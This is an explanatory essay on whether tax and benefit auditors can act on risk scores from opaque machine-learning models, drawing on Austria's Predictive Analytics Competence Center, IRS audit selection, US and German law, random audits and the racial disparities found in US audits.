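# Whether auditors can act on a risk prediction they cannot explain

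## How a risk score reaches a tax auditor

Tax and benefit authorities cannot check every return or claim, so they must choose which ones to examine. For a long time, experienced officials made that choice by reading files and looking for oddities. Many authorities now give part of the work to statistical models. These models learn from past cases and give each new case a risk score, a number expressing how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. If the score passes a set limit, the system flags the case for attention.

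A trained person can trace how some of these models turn data into a score, but nobody can do this for others, not even the people who built them. An auditor may therefore open a flagged company's file, find a high score with little or no indication of what produced it, and still have to decide where to look. If the auditor finds unpaid tax, they also have to defend the demand for it in writing to the company, and perhaps later in court. A score of "870 out of 999" does little to support that demand.

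People disagree about whether officials may act on a score like that. Some regard it as a lead, much like a tip from a neighbour, which needs no explanation. Others think officials must know the grounds before they do anything to anyone. There are also two technical answers, which are to keep the model and explain it with a separate method, or to use only models that people can follow. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "act", because an authority acts on a case several times, and the consequences for the taxpayer grow each time.

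### From score to penalty

Suppose a joinery firm near Graz declares much lower wages than other joineries of its size. A program processes the returns of thousands of companies and gives this one a risk score before any official has looked at it. Next comes audit selection, the choice of which taxpayers to examine. At this point nobody has found anything against the firm, and its wages may be low simply because it has efficient machines.

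Then an auditor goes through the firm's ledgers and payroll, asks questions, and compares the answers with the documents. If the firm owes more tax, the authority issues an assessment, its binding decision on the amount owed. The firm can expect reasons for the assessment. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected. The reasons must cover both the facts and the legal rules behind a decision.

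Penalty or prosecution comes last, and it is separate work with much more forceful tools. In the first six months of 2026, Austria's Anti-Fraud Office searched premises 132 times, gained access to bank accounts 108 times and made a first evaluation of about 17,600 possible tax offences, according to APA-OTS's press release *Bereits 26 Millionen Euro an Abgabenverkürzungen durch Amt für Betrugsbekämpfung aufgedeckt* (2026). Fines came to about €23.4 million. An audit takes some days of a bookkeeper's time and is much less intrusive than a house search, so an argument that justifies choosing a firm for an audit may not justify searching its premises.

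Benefit cases go through the same steps. A claimant gets a score, an inspector opens an inquiry, the authority cuts or reclaims the benefit, and in some cases a fine or a charge follows.

### Interpretability, explanation and justification

People use the word "explain" for at least three different things in this debate, and it helps to separate them early.

Interpretability is a property of the model. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems by what officials can do with them. In a hand-coded system, people wrote the rules. In a glass-box system, the rules come from data, but experts can still inspect them. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula in which each fact about the family has a weight that an outside examiner can look up. A model simple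 enough to follow in this way is called interpretable. Black-box systems are hard to inspect, even for experts. Rystrøm and colleagues include deep neural networks in this group, along with random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. These models are opaque because they are so complex, and full access to the code and data does not help.

The line between the two is blurry. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for a person to understand. Thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can be too.

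A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One such method is SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs. Opaque models can only be explained this way, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe such explanations as local approximations that do not trace the exact route from data to output. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model did. Its comprehensibility is how well the person who receives the output can understand why it came out that way. An explanation can have one without the other. An auditor may be unable to use a perfectly faithful printout of 300 weights, or may be satisfied by a simple sentence about low wages that misdescribes the model.

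The justification for a decision consists of the facts and legal rules that make it lawful. If the auditor finds that the joinery paid four workers in cash and left them off the payroll, that finding and the provisions on wage tax justify a demand for the tax on their pay. The model is not part of that justification. An engineer could fully explain how the model produced the firm's score and still have no evidence that the firm owed any tax.

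### What a high score is worth

An invented example shows how informative a flag can be. A tax authority receives 100,000 returns, of which 5,000 (5%) are wrong. Its model flags 1,000 returns, and auditors examine them all and find that 400 (40%) are wrong.

This model is very good for deciding which returns to audit. A flagged return has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for a return chosen at random. Auditors would therefore find about 400 errors in 1,000 flagged returns, but only about 50 in 1,000 random ones.

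But 600 of the 1,000 flagged returns are false positives, meaning that nothing is wrong with them. An official who treated every flag as a finding of error would be wrong about most of these returns.

The model flags 600 of the 95,000 correct returns, about 0.6%, and 8% of the wrong ones. A wrong return is therefore about 12.7 times as likely to be flagged as a correct one. Before the flag, the odds that a return is wrong are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 12.7, raising them to about 2 to 3, so about 40% of flagged returns are wrong. This share depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 1% of returns were wrong, the same model with the same two rates would flag about 705 returns in 100,000, of which 80 would be wrong. The share of flagged returns that are wrong would then be 11%.

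The flag also misses 4,600 of the 5,000 wrong returns, so an unflagged return still has a 4.6% chance of being wrong, only slightly below the average for all returns.

The 40% describes the flagged returns as a group and leaves out what matters most to the auditor, which is why a particular firm was flagged. Two firms can have the same score for unrelated reasons, one because of its wage bill and the other because of who its directors are. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell which reason applies to which firm.

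### The Austrian centre

Austria's finance ministry has used predictive models to find suspected tax fraud since 2014, and in 2016–17 it set up a special unit for them, the Predictive Analytics Competence Center. A 2016 amendment to the tax procedure law provided the legal basis. The ministry has told the public little about its methods, and the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*, a country-by-country survey, calls the ministry's report on them "particularly vague". *Exploring the Use of Predictive Analytics by Austrian Tax Authorities* (2025) gives a better account. Staudinger, Schuetz and Luketina worked with the centre for the paper and questioned the auditors who receive its cases.

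According to its own slides, *Predictive Analytics in der Finanzverwaltung* (2024), the Predictive Analytics Competence Center has more than 50 staff, half of them tax and customs specialists and half data scientists and programmers. In 2023 it scored about 6.5 million cases and ran about 27.5 million compliance checks. Some 376,000 cases looked implausible and went to a check, and the recovered tax came to €185.5 million. The trade news site RegFollower reported that the ministry announced €354 million in extra revenue for 2024, from 6.6 million tax cases and 23.4 million compliance cases.

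The models also seem to reduce the number of cases officials have to check. For employees' tax returns, the centre scores each case in under a second, using five or six models on average. The aim was to examine 40% fewer cases and recover the same amount. The centre says officials examined 40% fewer cases and recovered 40% more.

None of these figures corresponds to the 400 in 1,000 of the invented example. The 2023 total works out at roughly €490 per checked case, but the slides do not show how many of the 376,000 cases were wrong. Two official percentages are not hit rates either. *UG 15-Finanzverwaltung* (2026), an analysis by parliament's budget office, the Budgetdienst, reports that 51.2% of the cases at the ministry's VAT-fraud centre led to audits or coercive measures in 2024. That figure counts what officials did, whether or not they proved fraud, and the centre handled only about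 40 cases a year in 2021–23. The same analysis reports that 16.1% of the 54,000 people whom the financial police checked were working illegally, but it does not link those checks to any model's scores.

Staudinger and colleagues explain why a true hit rate is hard to measure. An audit takes half a year or longer to produce a result. When it finds something, the result is partly due to the auditor's work, which nobody can clearly separate from the model's contribution. Fraud that the auditor misses enters the records as a clean case, and those records train the next model.

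*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a report by Austria's court of audit (the Rechnungshof), found that the centre's main analysis platform and its real-time scoring were both in regular use in June 2024, but that the ministry had not done an AI-specific risk classification for either.

### How the centre picks a company

A risk score is only one of the ways a company can be selected for a tax audit. Staudinger and colleagues list the others. The authority picks companies that have gone longest without an audit and draws some at random. A program from the Federal Computing Center adds more by criteria that neither taxpayers nor tax offices know. Officials also choose individual companies because of warning signs such as gross inconsistencies in a return, a reorganisation, or a complaint from a third party. Austrian auditors were therefore already used to receiving cases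 without a reason. With the risk models, there is now a reason of some sort, because the model has flagged the company as a likely offender, and the auditor wants to know why.

When the authority selects taxpayers based on risk, it looks for those who will probably owe at least €10,000 more than they declared. The centre has two quite different ways of finding them.

For ordinary company audits it relies on machine learning alone. The ministry has records of many past audits, and the centre's data scientists sort the audited companies into clusters of similar firms. For each cluster they train a classifier, a model that learns from the outcomes of those audits to separate likely fraud from the rest. A new case is assigned to the cluster it most resembles and is scored by that cluster's classifier. The joinery's wages would thus be compared with those of similar firms, not with a software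 company's. Suspicious cases receive a high score and go to the auditors. The centre also tried adding rules written by tax experts, but left them out because they did not improve the predictions. This was presumably sensible for accuracy, but it removed the part of the system that would have been easiest to explain.

For missing trader fraud, the centre uses about 150 rules rather than a trained model, because new variants appear before there are enough past examples to train one. In the basic form of this fraud, a company buys goods from another EU country free of VAT, sells them at home with VAT added, and disappears before paying that VAT to the state, while its customer claims the same VAT back. These companies do not last long, so the centre scores all current cases twice a month. A tax specialist who spots a new variant can have it written into a rule without waiting for data.

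Every rule that fires adds to a score between 0 and 999, and the highest-scoring cases go to auditors. A data scientist sets each rule's weight by hand, which is difficult because a rule that means little alone may mean a great deal in combination with another. The data scientist can also switch off rules that do not suit a case. A traffic-light label next to each rule on the screen shows whether its weight is low, medium or high. The score ranks cases, so one with 800 points deserves attention before one with 700, but it does not measure the probability of fraud, and 800 points does not mean an 80% chance. By contrast, the centre's slides define the risk value from its cluster models as the probability of finding a "red" case.

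Staudinger and colleagues give four of the rules as examples. The last column, added for this report, shows what an auditor could use from each one.

| Weight | The rule fires when | What the auditor can look up |
|---|---|---|
| High | someone at the company is linked to another company on the watchlist of Eurofisc, the EU states' warning network for VAT fraud | the person, the other company and the watchlist entry |
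| High | a predictive model gives the company a high overall risk score | the score |
| Medium | the company has fewer than four employees | the payroll |
| Low | more than 13 companies share its address | the company register |

Three of these rules are based on facts about the company that an auditor can check and the company can dispute. The second rule also has a condition, a weight and a label, but its condition is the output of another model, so an auditor who wants to know the reason for it has to examine that model. Adding a layer of readable rules does not make a system interpretable if some of the rules only pass on the output of an opaque model.

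### The text that comes with a rule

A data scientist who adds a rule can write a short text explaining why it points to fraud, and the auditor receives the texts of the rules that fired. This is easy for a rule that came from an expert, who already knew the reason for it. Staudinger and colleagues report that a rule based on an opaque model can only occasionally be given such a text, and that the text is often vague, because it is almost impossible for a human to understand how the model reaches its result.

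The texts are stored in the rule base with the rules, so they were written before the case arose. This works for a rule such as "fewer than four employees", because the reason is the same for every company that triggers it. It is a further difficulty for a model's scores, though the paper does not spell this out. A high score may result from the wage bill in one company and from the pattern of purchases in another, and no sentence written in advance can be right about both unless it is too general to help with either. A useful text would have to be generated for each case, by a method that examines how the model used that company's data. The centre was researching how to do this when Staudinger and colleagues wrote.

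Auditors may also get other material, such as areas of a company's reports that stand out or a predicted amount of back tax. Some of this is useful even when the model is hard to understand. Staudinger and colleagues give the example of a company whose documents all look sound to an auditor, but whose personnel costs are far below those of similar companies. The centre can see this because it also has the similar companies' figures. Such a hint gives the auditor a question to put to the company, although it doesn't explain how the classifier works.

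### What the auditors reported

The limited evidence on how auditors respond to all this comes from Staudinger and colleagues, who held two interviews with experts from the centre and sent 13 questions to 146 tax auditors in Vienna and Graz. Of those auditors, 31 (21.2%) replied. The researchers grouped the answers by theme and quoted from them, but did not count how many auditors held each opinion.

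"The first question team leaders always ask is why a company should be audited." The remark comes from an interview with the centre's own people, so it is second-hand evidence of what team leaders want. But the centre has to answer that question, and it has little reason to invent a demand that it has trouble meeting.

Staudinger and colleagues write that many of the auditors who responded received too little information on why the system had selected a case. One complained that it was often impossible to understand the chosen focus of an audit, and that "background information on the selection of cases is not communicated". Another could not always reconstruct the information that came from the models. They attribute this partly to a difference in standards, since a data scientist can count extracting even a small clue from an opaque model as a success, while the same clue may be of no use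 to someone who has to plan an audit around it. Some of the missing information may also have existed but never been passed on. The first auditor's complaint fits that explanation at least as well, and a better method for explaining the model would not fix the problem.

Other respondents worried about getting too much information. One auditor admitted that "one is tempted to work off only the PACC points" (PACC stands for the centre's name) to finish a case quickly. The same person feared that young colleagues would rush into evaluations and diagrams before they had an overall impression of the company. The centre evidently shares the concern, since it recommends a regular full audit regardless of the hints. Another respondent wrote that hints led auditors to material they would otherwise not have seen, but that auditors were not so well versed in it. This suggests that hints can widen an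 audit as well as narrow it.

Staudinger and colleagues also note that auditors must audit every selected case. An auditor who finds the reasons for a flag unconvincing cannot send the file back, so the reasons do not serve as a check on the selection at this stage.

The 31 replies support only limited conclusions. The other 115 auditors may have had no complaints, or no time to reply. Even if all 31 had said the same thing, the share of the 146 who agreed could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. The survey covered offices in only two cities. The quoted answers do not show whether the writer was thinking of a company audit, where classifiers make the entire selection, or a VAT audit, where the paper describes the risk analysis as transparent and the auditor as informed of the reasons. The survey also collected opinions about hints, and nobody compared audits with and without reasons to see which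 found more unpaid tax. The study does establish that some auditors who work with these flags wish they had the reasons, and that the people who produce the flags know this.

### Why a case was chosen and what the audit proved

Staudinger and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from this: "Without comprehensibility, tax authorities cannot claim back taxes due to insufficient provable cause." They mean the comprehensibility of the prediction, and they advise the authority to try to provide it another way when a model cannot.

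The sentence joins two separate questions. The first is why the authority chose the joinery, which depends on the score. The second is what the joinery owes, which depends on wages, and the four workers in the workshop settle it. Staudinger and colleagues write that, to claim more tax, an auditor must document exactly which problems in the taxpayer's files form the basis of the claim, along with the reason for the payment and its amount. A demand can meet this standard without mentioning clusters or classifiers, and explaining the model would not fix one that fails it. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance makes the same distinction. Its web page *Predictive Analytics Competence Center* describes the centre as a service department that supplies information on high-risk cases, and states that only the auditing bodies make demands for more tax.

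The claim that auditors need an explanation for a risk score is plausible in a weaker form, that an explanation helps them find proof. An auditor who knows that the wage bill raised the score will ask for the time sheets on the first morning. One who has only the score may spend the week on travel expenses, find nothing, and have no grounds to demand more tax. This does not mean that a tax demand based on sound proof fails because nobody can explain the score that started the search.

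## The view that a flag is only a lead and needs no explanation

An auditor who finds four unrecorded workers at the joinery can defend the tax demand without mentioning the score. People who regard a flag as only a lead argue from such cases that it moves a file to the top of the pile but proves nothing about the firm. If the model flags an honest firm, they say, the auditor will find nothing and close the file.

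Under this view, an authority that does not explain its flags still has to show in some other way that they are accurate and fair, since officials would otherwise just be trusting the model. It can count how often flagged cases turn out to contain errors, compare that rate with the rate in randomly chosen cases, and check whether it audits some groups more than their errors would justify.

### Tips and random audits

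Tax authorities already act on leads they cannot explain. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses individuals to audit mainly by predictive algorithms and simple automatic rules, and to a lesser extent from tips by whistleblowers and other outsiders. The IRS can follow up a letter even if it comes from a dismissed bookkeeper with a grudge. If the letter only names a taxpayer to check, it tells the auditor less than a score with a measured hit rate would.

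But most useful tips contain more than that. "He pays the men in cash on Fridays" is a claim about the firm that an auditor can check. A score of 870 contains no such claim, so a good tip is more like one of the readable rules in the Austrian system than the output of an opaque model.

Random audits are a better comparison. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS selects about 15,000 returns a year at random under its National Research Program and examines them almost line by line. Nobody suspects these taxpayers of anything. In the invented example of 100,000 returns, 95 of every 100 random audits would fall on people with correct returns, compared with 60 of every 100 audits of flagged returns. If the state may audit people at random, it seems odd to forbid it from auditing flagged returns because it can't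 explain the flags.

However, someone chosen at random can be given a complete explanation, which is that a computer drew their return and every similar return had the same chance. That answers the question most people would ask, "Why me and not my neighbour?", which an opaque model's flag leaves unanswered. Random audits establish that the state needs no suspicion to look at someone's books, but they don't by themselves justify singling people out on grounds that nobody can state.

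### What the law asks before an inquiry

American law is lenient with the tax authority here. In March 1963 the IRS ordered Mr Powell, the president of the William Penn Laundry, to produce the firm's records for 1958 and 1959. It had already examined the returns for those years once, and the three-year limit had passed, so it could claim more tax only if there had been fraud. Powell asked what grounds the IRS had for believing there was fraud, and the agent refused to tell him.

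An appeals court sided with Powell, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the agency in *United States v. Powell* (1964). It held that the IRS can enforce such an order, known as a summons, without probable cause. The agency must show that the investigation has a legitimate purpose, that the material may be relevant to it, that the agency does not already have the information, and that officials have followed the required steps. Justice Harlan, who wrote the opinion, thought a stricter test would force the tax commissioner into court over "the very subject which he desires to investigate". He also quoted an earlier ruling that a trade regulator could investigate on suspicion that the law was being violated "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not".

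A risk score is surely at least as good a reason as wanting assurance that the law is being followed. But *Powell* concerned a summons, not how the IRS picks returns, and the agent had sworn that he had reason to suspect overstated expenses. The justices let him withhold that reason, but they did not consider an official who could not state one.

The majority also said a judge can refuse to enforce a summons that the IRS issued in bad faith, for instance to harass someone or to pressure them into settling another dispute. The taxpayer has to prove the bad faith. This exception suits cases against a vindictive official much better than cases about a skewed model, because a model has no motive. Justice Douglas, writing for the three dissenters, would have required the IRS to convince a court that it was not acting capriciously in reopening the closed years.

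Congress later protected the selection formulas themselves. The best-known formula produces the DIF score, which the IRS's *Disclosure of Official Information*, part of its staff manual, defines as a computer score of a return's "examination potential". According to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Congress added the protection in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, after the court had upheld an order to release tapes of audit data and the Supreme Court had put that order on hold. Under the clause, now in section 6103(b)(2) of the tax title of the *2021 U.S. Code* (2021), no law requires the disclosure of audit-selection standards, or of the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. A lawyer at the IRS (2019) advised a colleague that the agency would withhold a DIF score on this basis, so taxpayers cannot count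 on learning their own scores.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that a 1998 act requires the IRS to explain to taxpayers why it selects returns for audit. This requirement is compatible with the secrecy clause only if the explanation stays fairly general.

Section 88(5) of Germany's tax code allows authorities to use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need further checks. They must not publish details of these systems if that could endanger the consistency and lawfulness of taxation. In return, they must select enough cases at random for officials to review in full, have officials examine the cases the system flags, let officials select other cases themselves, and regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives. An English translation of the code, posted online as *Fifth Chapter. Limited liability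 of public officials*, contains a similar limit on what individuals can learn about their own data. The authority can withhold information that would allow conclusions about the design of a risk system if this would seriously hinder the discovery of relevant facts.

The random checks cover a meaningful share of cases. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, a German state's court of audit, reports that the state's tax office had set a quota of 3% of income tax cases and cut it to 2%, the level in the other states, from the 2018 tax year. That is one case in 50, compared with roughly one return in 10,000 for the American research audits, although those audits go much deeper than an official's review of a file.

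Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for German judges' associations while the law was still a draft, objected that the secret instructions and risk systems gave the executive too much of the legislature's work. If parliament writes the tax law but officials privately decide which breaches to look for, the officials have a good deal of say over what the law means in practice.

These statutes support only part of the lead view. They allow an authority to keep its grounds from the taxpayer and the public, but they were plainly written for grounds that someone inside the authority knows. Black and colleagues write that the DIF formula, for example, has historically been a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method that gives each item on the return a weight and adds up the results. A statistician at the IRS could follow that formula, even though taxpayers are not allowed to see it. The statistician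 could not follow an opaque model, and a rule about secrecy does not settle whether that is acceptable.

### The gaming argument

Authorities defend the secrecy on the grounds that evaders who knew the criteria would adjust to avoid them. If the joinery's owner learned that a wage bill more than 30% below that of similar firms triggers a flag, the owner could declare wages 29% below and keep paying four men in cash. A fraudster who knew that 14 companies at one address look suspicious could register only 13 there and rent a letterbox elsewhere for the rest.

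This worry is serious for cut-offs and weights but weaker for other kinds of information, because some facts are hard for a taxpayer to alter. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, note that the US government has publicly said it uses child custody and birth records to check who may claim a child. A parent who knows this still cannot change the birth record. In other cases, avoiding a flag means paying some of the missing tax. If the joinery declares higher wages to avoid a flag, it also pays more wage tax, though less than it owes.

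The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers and digital rights campaigners, disputed the argument for secrecy in a submission to the German parliament. It pointed out that somebody always knows the rules, and that even a few insiders could use them to doctor their own returns or help others do so. It also thought the rules were unlikely to stay secret permanently, given how much money the details could be worth. Secrecy would then keep the rules from honest taxpayers but not from the best-connected evaders. Still, rules that leak to a few people do less damage than published ones, so the objection is a stronger reason to change the rules often and monitor insiders than to publish the rules.

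The gaming argument doesn't justify keeping the reason for a score from the auditor, because it concerns only who else may learn it. An auditor who reads that the wage bill raised the joinery's score is already required to keep tax matters confidential.

### Testing a model by its results

The simplest substitute for an explanation is a hit rate, the share of audits that lead to a change in the return. The IRS uses the opposite measure, the no-change rate, which would be 60% in the invented example. A high no-change rate means that the agency's staff spend much of their time auditing people who did nothing wrong.

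Even this simple measure involves a choice. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes a pilot of a new model for choosing individual returns to audit. The model brought in more tax per hour of examination but also led to more audits that ended with no change to the return. Both can happen if a few very large errors outweigh many audits that change nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model, and explaining its individual scores would not have made that decision easier.

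A hit rate also covers only the cases auditors examined. If a model never flags dentists, auditors find no errors among them, and the records make dentists look honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is the main reason for random audits. Only a random sample would reveal the 4,600 wrong returns that the model in the invented example missed.

Critics object that random audits burden honest people and aren't directed at known trouble spots. Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, tried to reduce these problems by combining random and targeted audits. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, gives riskier bins a higher chance of selection, and draws at random within each bin. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the IRS can weight the results to represent all filers. For example, a return with a one-in-ten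 chance of selection counts as ten returns.

In a made-up example, a tax authority audits one in ten of the 10,000 returns it classes as risky and one in a hundred of the other 90,000. It finds 300 errors in the first 1,000 audits and 27 in the other 900. About 17% of the audited returns were wrong, but that overstates the rate for all returns because risky ones were audited more often. Weighting each error by the number of returns each audit represents gives an estimated 300 × 10 + 27 × 100 = 5,700 wrong returns, or 5.7% of all 100,000.

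This method gives a noisier estimate, because each error found in the safer group counts a hundred times. In tests on past IRS research audits, Henderson and colleagues recovered about as much tax this way as with the usual methods. Always picking the highest predicted amounts also did well on revenue but gave a badly biased picture of the population. A small share of random picks removed much of that bias.

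Random audits can also show a mismatch between who makes errors and who gets audited. Black and colleagues used about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and found that the share of people understating their tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning close to $1 million.

Black and colleagues then trained their own models on the random audits to see what would change the pattern. More flexible models that predicted *whether* a return was wrong were more accurate, and they shifted audits from high earners to middle earners. Models that predicted *how much* tax was missing shifted audits towards high earners and raised more revenue. When the researchers chose audits purely by revenue relative to the agency's costs, nearly all of them fell on lower-income people, because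 auditing them by mail is cheap. They learned this by changing the target and counting who was selected, without asking why any particular person had a high score.

### The racial disparity in US audits

The best evidence for outcome tests comes from Elzayn and colleagues, who examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They estimate that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. The IRS does not record race or use it to select returns.

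Since the researchers did not know anyone's race either, they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in two ways. The first averages audit rates, counting a taxpayer with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap, because some Black taxpayers' audits are counted as those of non-Black taxpayers. The second measures how steeply the audit rate rises with the probability, which tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things such as poverty. The true figure should lie between the two. The researchers checked this on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race, and the errors were in the expected directions.

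Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more even among claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax.

The researchers traced a large part of the disparity to a policy choice. The main audit programme for the credit was designed to find overclaimed credits rather than all underreported tax. The largest amounts of missing tax were on the returns of people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Black taxpayers' returns more often had mistakes about which children a claimant could list. When the researchers simulated a programme that looked for all underreported tax, it audited Black claimants less than others and found more missing tax, though each audit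 cost more.

An explanation of each flag would probably not have revealed this bias, which is only visible across many cases. A mother who asked why the IRS had picked her might have heard that its records did not show her son living with her. That reason is sensible and might well have been true, but she would not have learned from it that the agency was giving far less attention to a contractor who had left $40,000 off his return.

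Finding the cause did require some explanation, however. The researchers had to know what the programme was designed to detect, and they built their own models to test the effect of a different aim. They also found signs that the prediction model itself added to the gap, because the available data may predict errors better for one race than for another. They could publish little about this because the details of the real model are confidential.

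### When a lead costs money

The lead argument depends on an audit being a small imposition. That may be fair for the joinery, which has a bookkeeper and loses a few days, but it is harder to defend for someone on a low wage. Elzayn and colleagues report that 94% of the audits of people claiming the credit in 2014 were done by mail, and that about two-thirds took place before the IRS had paid the refund. The IRS typically freezes the refund until the audit ends. The average credit was $2,122, and a family with three children could receive up to $6,143.

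If the claimant does not answer in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim, even though no auditor has found an error. The claimant may have moved or not understood the letter. Defenders of the lead view can correctly reply that the legal ground for refusing the money is the missing proof, not the score, but a claimant with the same papers and no flag would have been paid without proving anything. The idea that a flag proves nothing and costs the claimant nothing holds for audits in which an official has to find an error, but not for those in which a claimant can lose the money by not replying.

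People also used less judgment in selecting these returns for audit than the word "lead" implies. A programme that combined rules with risk scores selected about three-quarters of the audited returns claiming the credit, and no examiner reviewed those selections before the audits began.

Mail audits may have a cost for the authority as well. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that people generally reported their taxes much better after a face-to-face audit, but mail audits sometimes made later compliance worse. A flag that leads to a pointless letter could therefore reduce the tax collected in later years.

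One answer is to demand better accuracy, because an honest taxpayer loses the same time whether or not the letter explains the model. This argument is partly convincing. The claimant needs to know which item is in doubt and which documents would settle it, and an authority can provide that without explaining any score.

A score can also influence what happens once the audit has started. One of the IRS models that TIGTA reviewed lists the top three issues to examine on an individual's return. The examiner and their manager can add or remove issues. If they mostly accept the list, an audit with no change shows that those three items were in order but doesn't show whether the rest of the return was correct. The hit rate then depends on the examiner's habits as well as the model. TIGTA suggested comparing the issues the model recommended with those that examiners pursued, and checking which led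 to more tax. Similarly, the court of audit in Rheinland-Pfalz says that officials reviewing random cases must not limit their checks to the system's prompts. Whether reasons steer inspectors well or badly has to be tested by experiment.

### Who can run the tests

On paper, the IRS's use of AI largely fits the view that a flag is only a lead. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025. Of these, 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those 43 were in operation. In most of these compliance uses, the AI produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue the case.

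The tests that are supposed to replace explanation are in a worse state. TIGTA found that the IRS had tested its models before launch with pilots and checks against past audits, but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they outperformed the old methods. The division responsible for the model that scores mid-sized corporations had no specific data on audit results, and the large partnerships that another model had picked were still under examination. The IRS agreed to set up a measurement plan, subject to staffing, but around the same time it was losing many of the people who would do the work. GAO reports that the team overseeing AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, and officials expect fewer audits, which would leave less data on whether the models are right.

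Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap. Of the 126 uses, 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research. Elzayn and colleagues could do their study because the IRS and the Treasury gave them access, and economists from both were on the team. Earlier outside research relied on county estimates and found that the ten most heavily audited counties were predominantly Black. That was suggestive, but the estimates revealed little about individual taxpayers or the cause.

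A defender of secrecy does not have to accept this. An authority could publish what each model is meant to detect, the kinds of data it uses, its no-change rate and its audit rates by income and race, while showing the weights and cut-offs only to vetted researchers and official inspectors. None of the published information would help the joinery's owner set a wage bill. For the tax credit audits, the most revealing fact was the programme's aim, which the IRS had already made public.

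Inspectors already have some of this access, but their published reports give everyone else less. In TIGTA's report, rows of asterisks replace whole paragraphs about the return selection models. Inspectors also depend on the agency's own records, and in 2026 GAO found that several AI tools for building criminal cases were missing from the IRS inventory. GAO's older review, *IRS Return Selection*, advised that consistently recording and reviewing the rationale for selecting returns can reduce error and unfairness.

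The random research audits have a similar problem. The IRS began testing AI to choose returns for them in the 2019 filing season, and FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, reported that GAO found the documentation of those models incomplete. This matters more than it would for an ordinary audit programme because all the other audits are measured against the research audits. If the agency cannot reconstruct each return's chance of selection, nobody can weight the sample to make it representative.

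## The view that officials must know the grounds before they act

People who hold that officials must know the grounds for a flag want someone to check each flag before the authority acts on it. A model's hit rate describes its performance over thousands of cases, so it can't show whether the flag is right in the joinery owner's case.

Proponents of this view argue that when the state uses its power on someone, it owes that person reasons they can dispute. They add that an official who cannot say why the system flagged a case cannot check whether the flag makes sense. In their view, approving flags without being able to check them adds nothing to the system's selection, although the authority will present the result as a human decision.

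The invented example, in which 400 of 1,000 flagged returns are wrong, shows how much such a check could help. Suppose officials see the reasons and drop 200 flags that seem to have an innocent explanation, such as a new machine that replaced half the workforce. They misjudge 10 of these. Auditors then find 390 errors in 800 audits, a hit rate of about 49%, and 190 honest taxpayers avoid an audit. Officials who see only the flag would have to drop 200 cases at random, which would remove about 80 wrong returns and 120 correct ones and leave the hit rate at 40%.

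Officials usually have the firm's file as well as the model's flag, though, and may find the invoice for the new machine themselves. They can then check the firm even if they cannot check the model's reasoning. The argument is therefore strongest where officials have little time or little other evidence, and experiments are needed to find out how far they defer to a score in practice. The view also doesn't require officials to follow every calculation. A reason such as "wages 35% below those of similar joineries" is enough, because an auditor can test it and the owner can answer it.

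### Reasons as respect for a person

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, give the fullest philosophical version of this view. They accept that giving reasons has useful effects, such as helping courts review decisions and exposing bias. But they think the state owes people reasons regardless of these effects, because someone who knows why the state acted can judge for herself whether it treated her properly. They quote the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power".

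Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who turns down a request for benefits and refuses to say why. Instead, she explains who appointed her, under which law, and what she does to avoid bias. All of this may be true, but the applicant still doesn't know why the request was refused. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an authority does much the same when it publishes a model's design and training data but cannot explain its output in a particular case.

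Hit rates and audit rates by income or race face the same objection. They are second-order reasons, which here means reasons to trust the model rather than reasons to think that a particular firm underpaid. Sarid and Ben-Zvi allow an agency to rely on second-order reasons when it has to choose between options and the facts don't favour any of them. A risk score is different because it is supposed to reflect facts that make an error more likely, and the authority acts on those facts without being able to name them.

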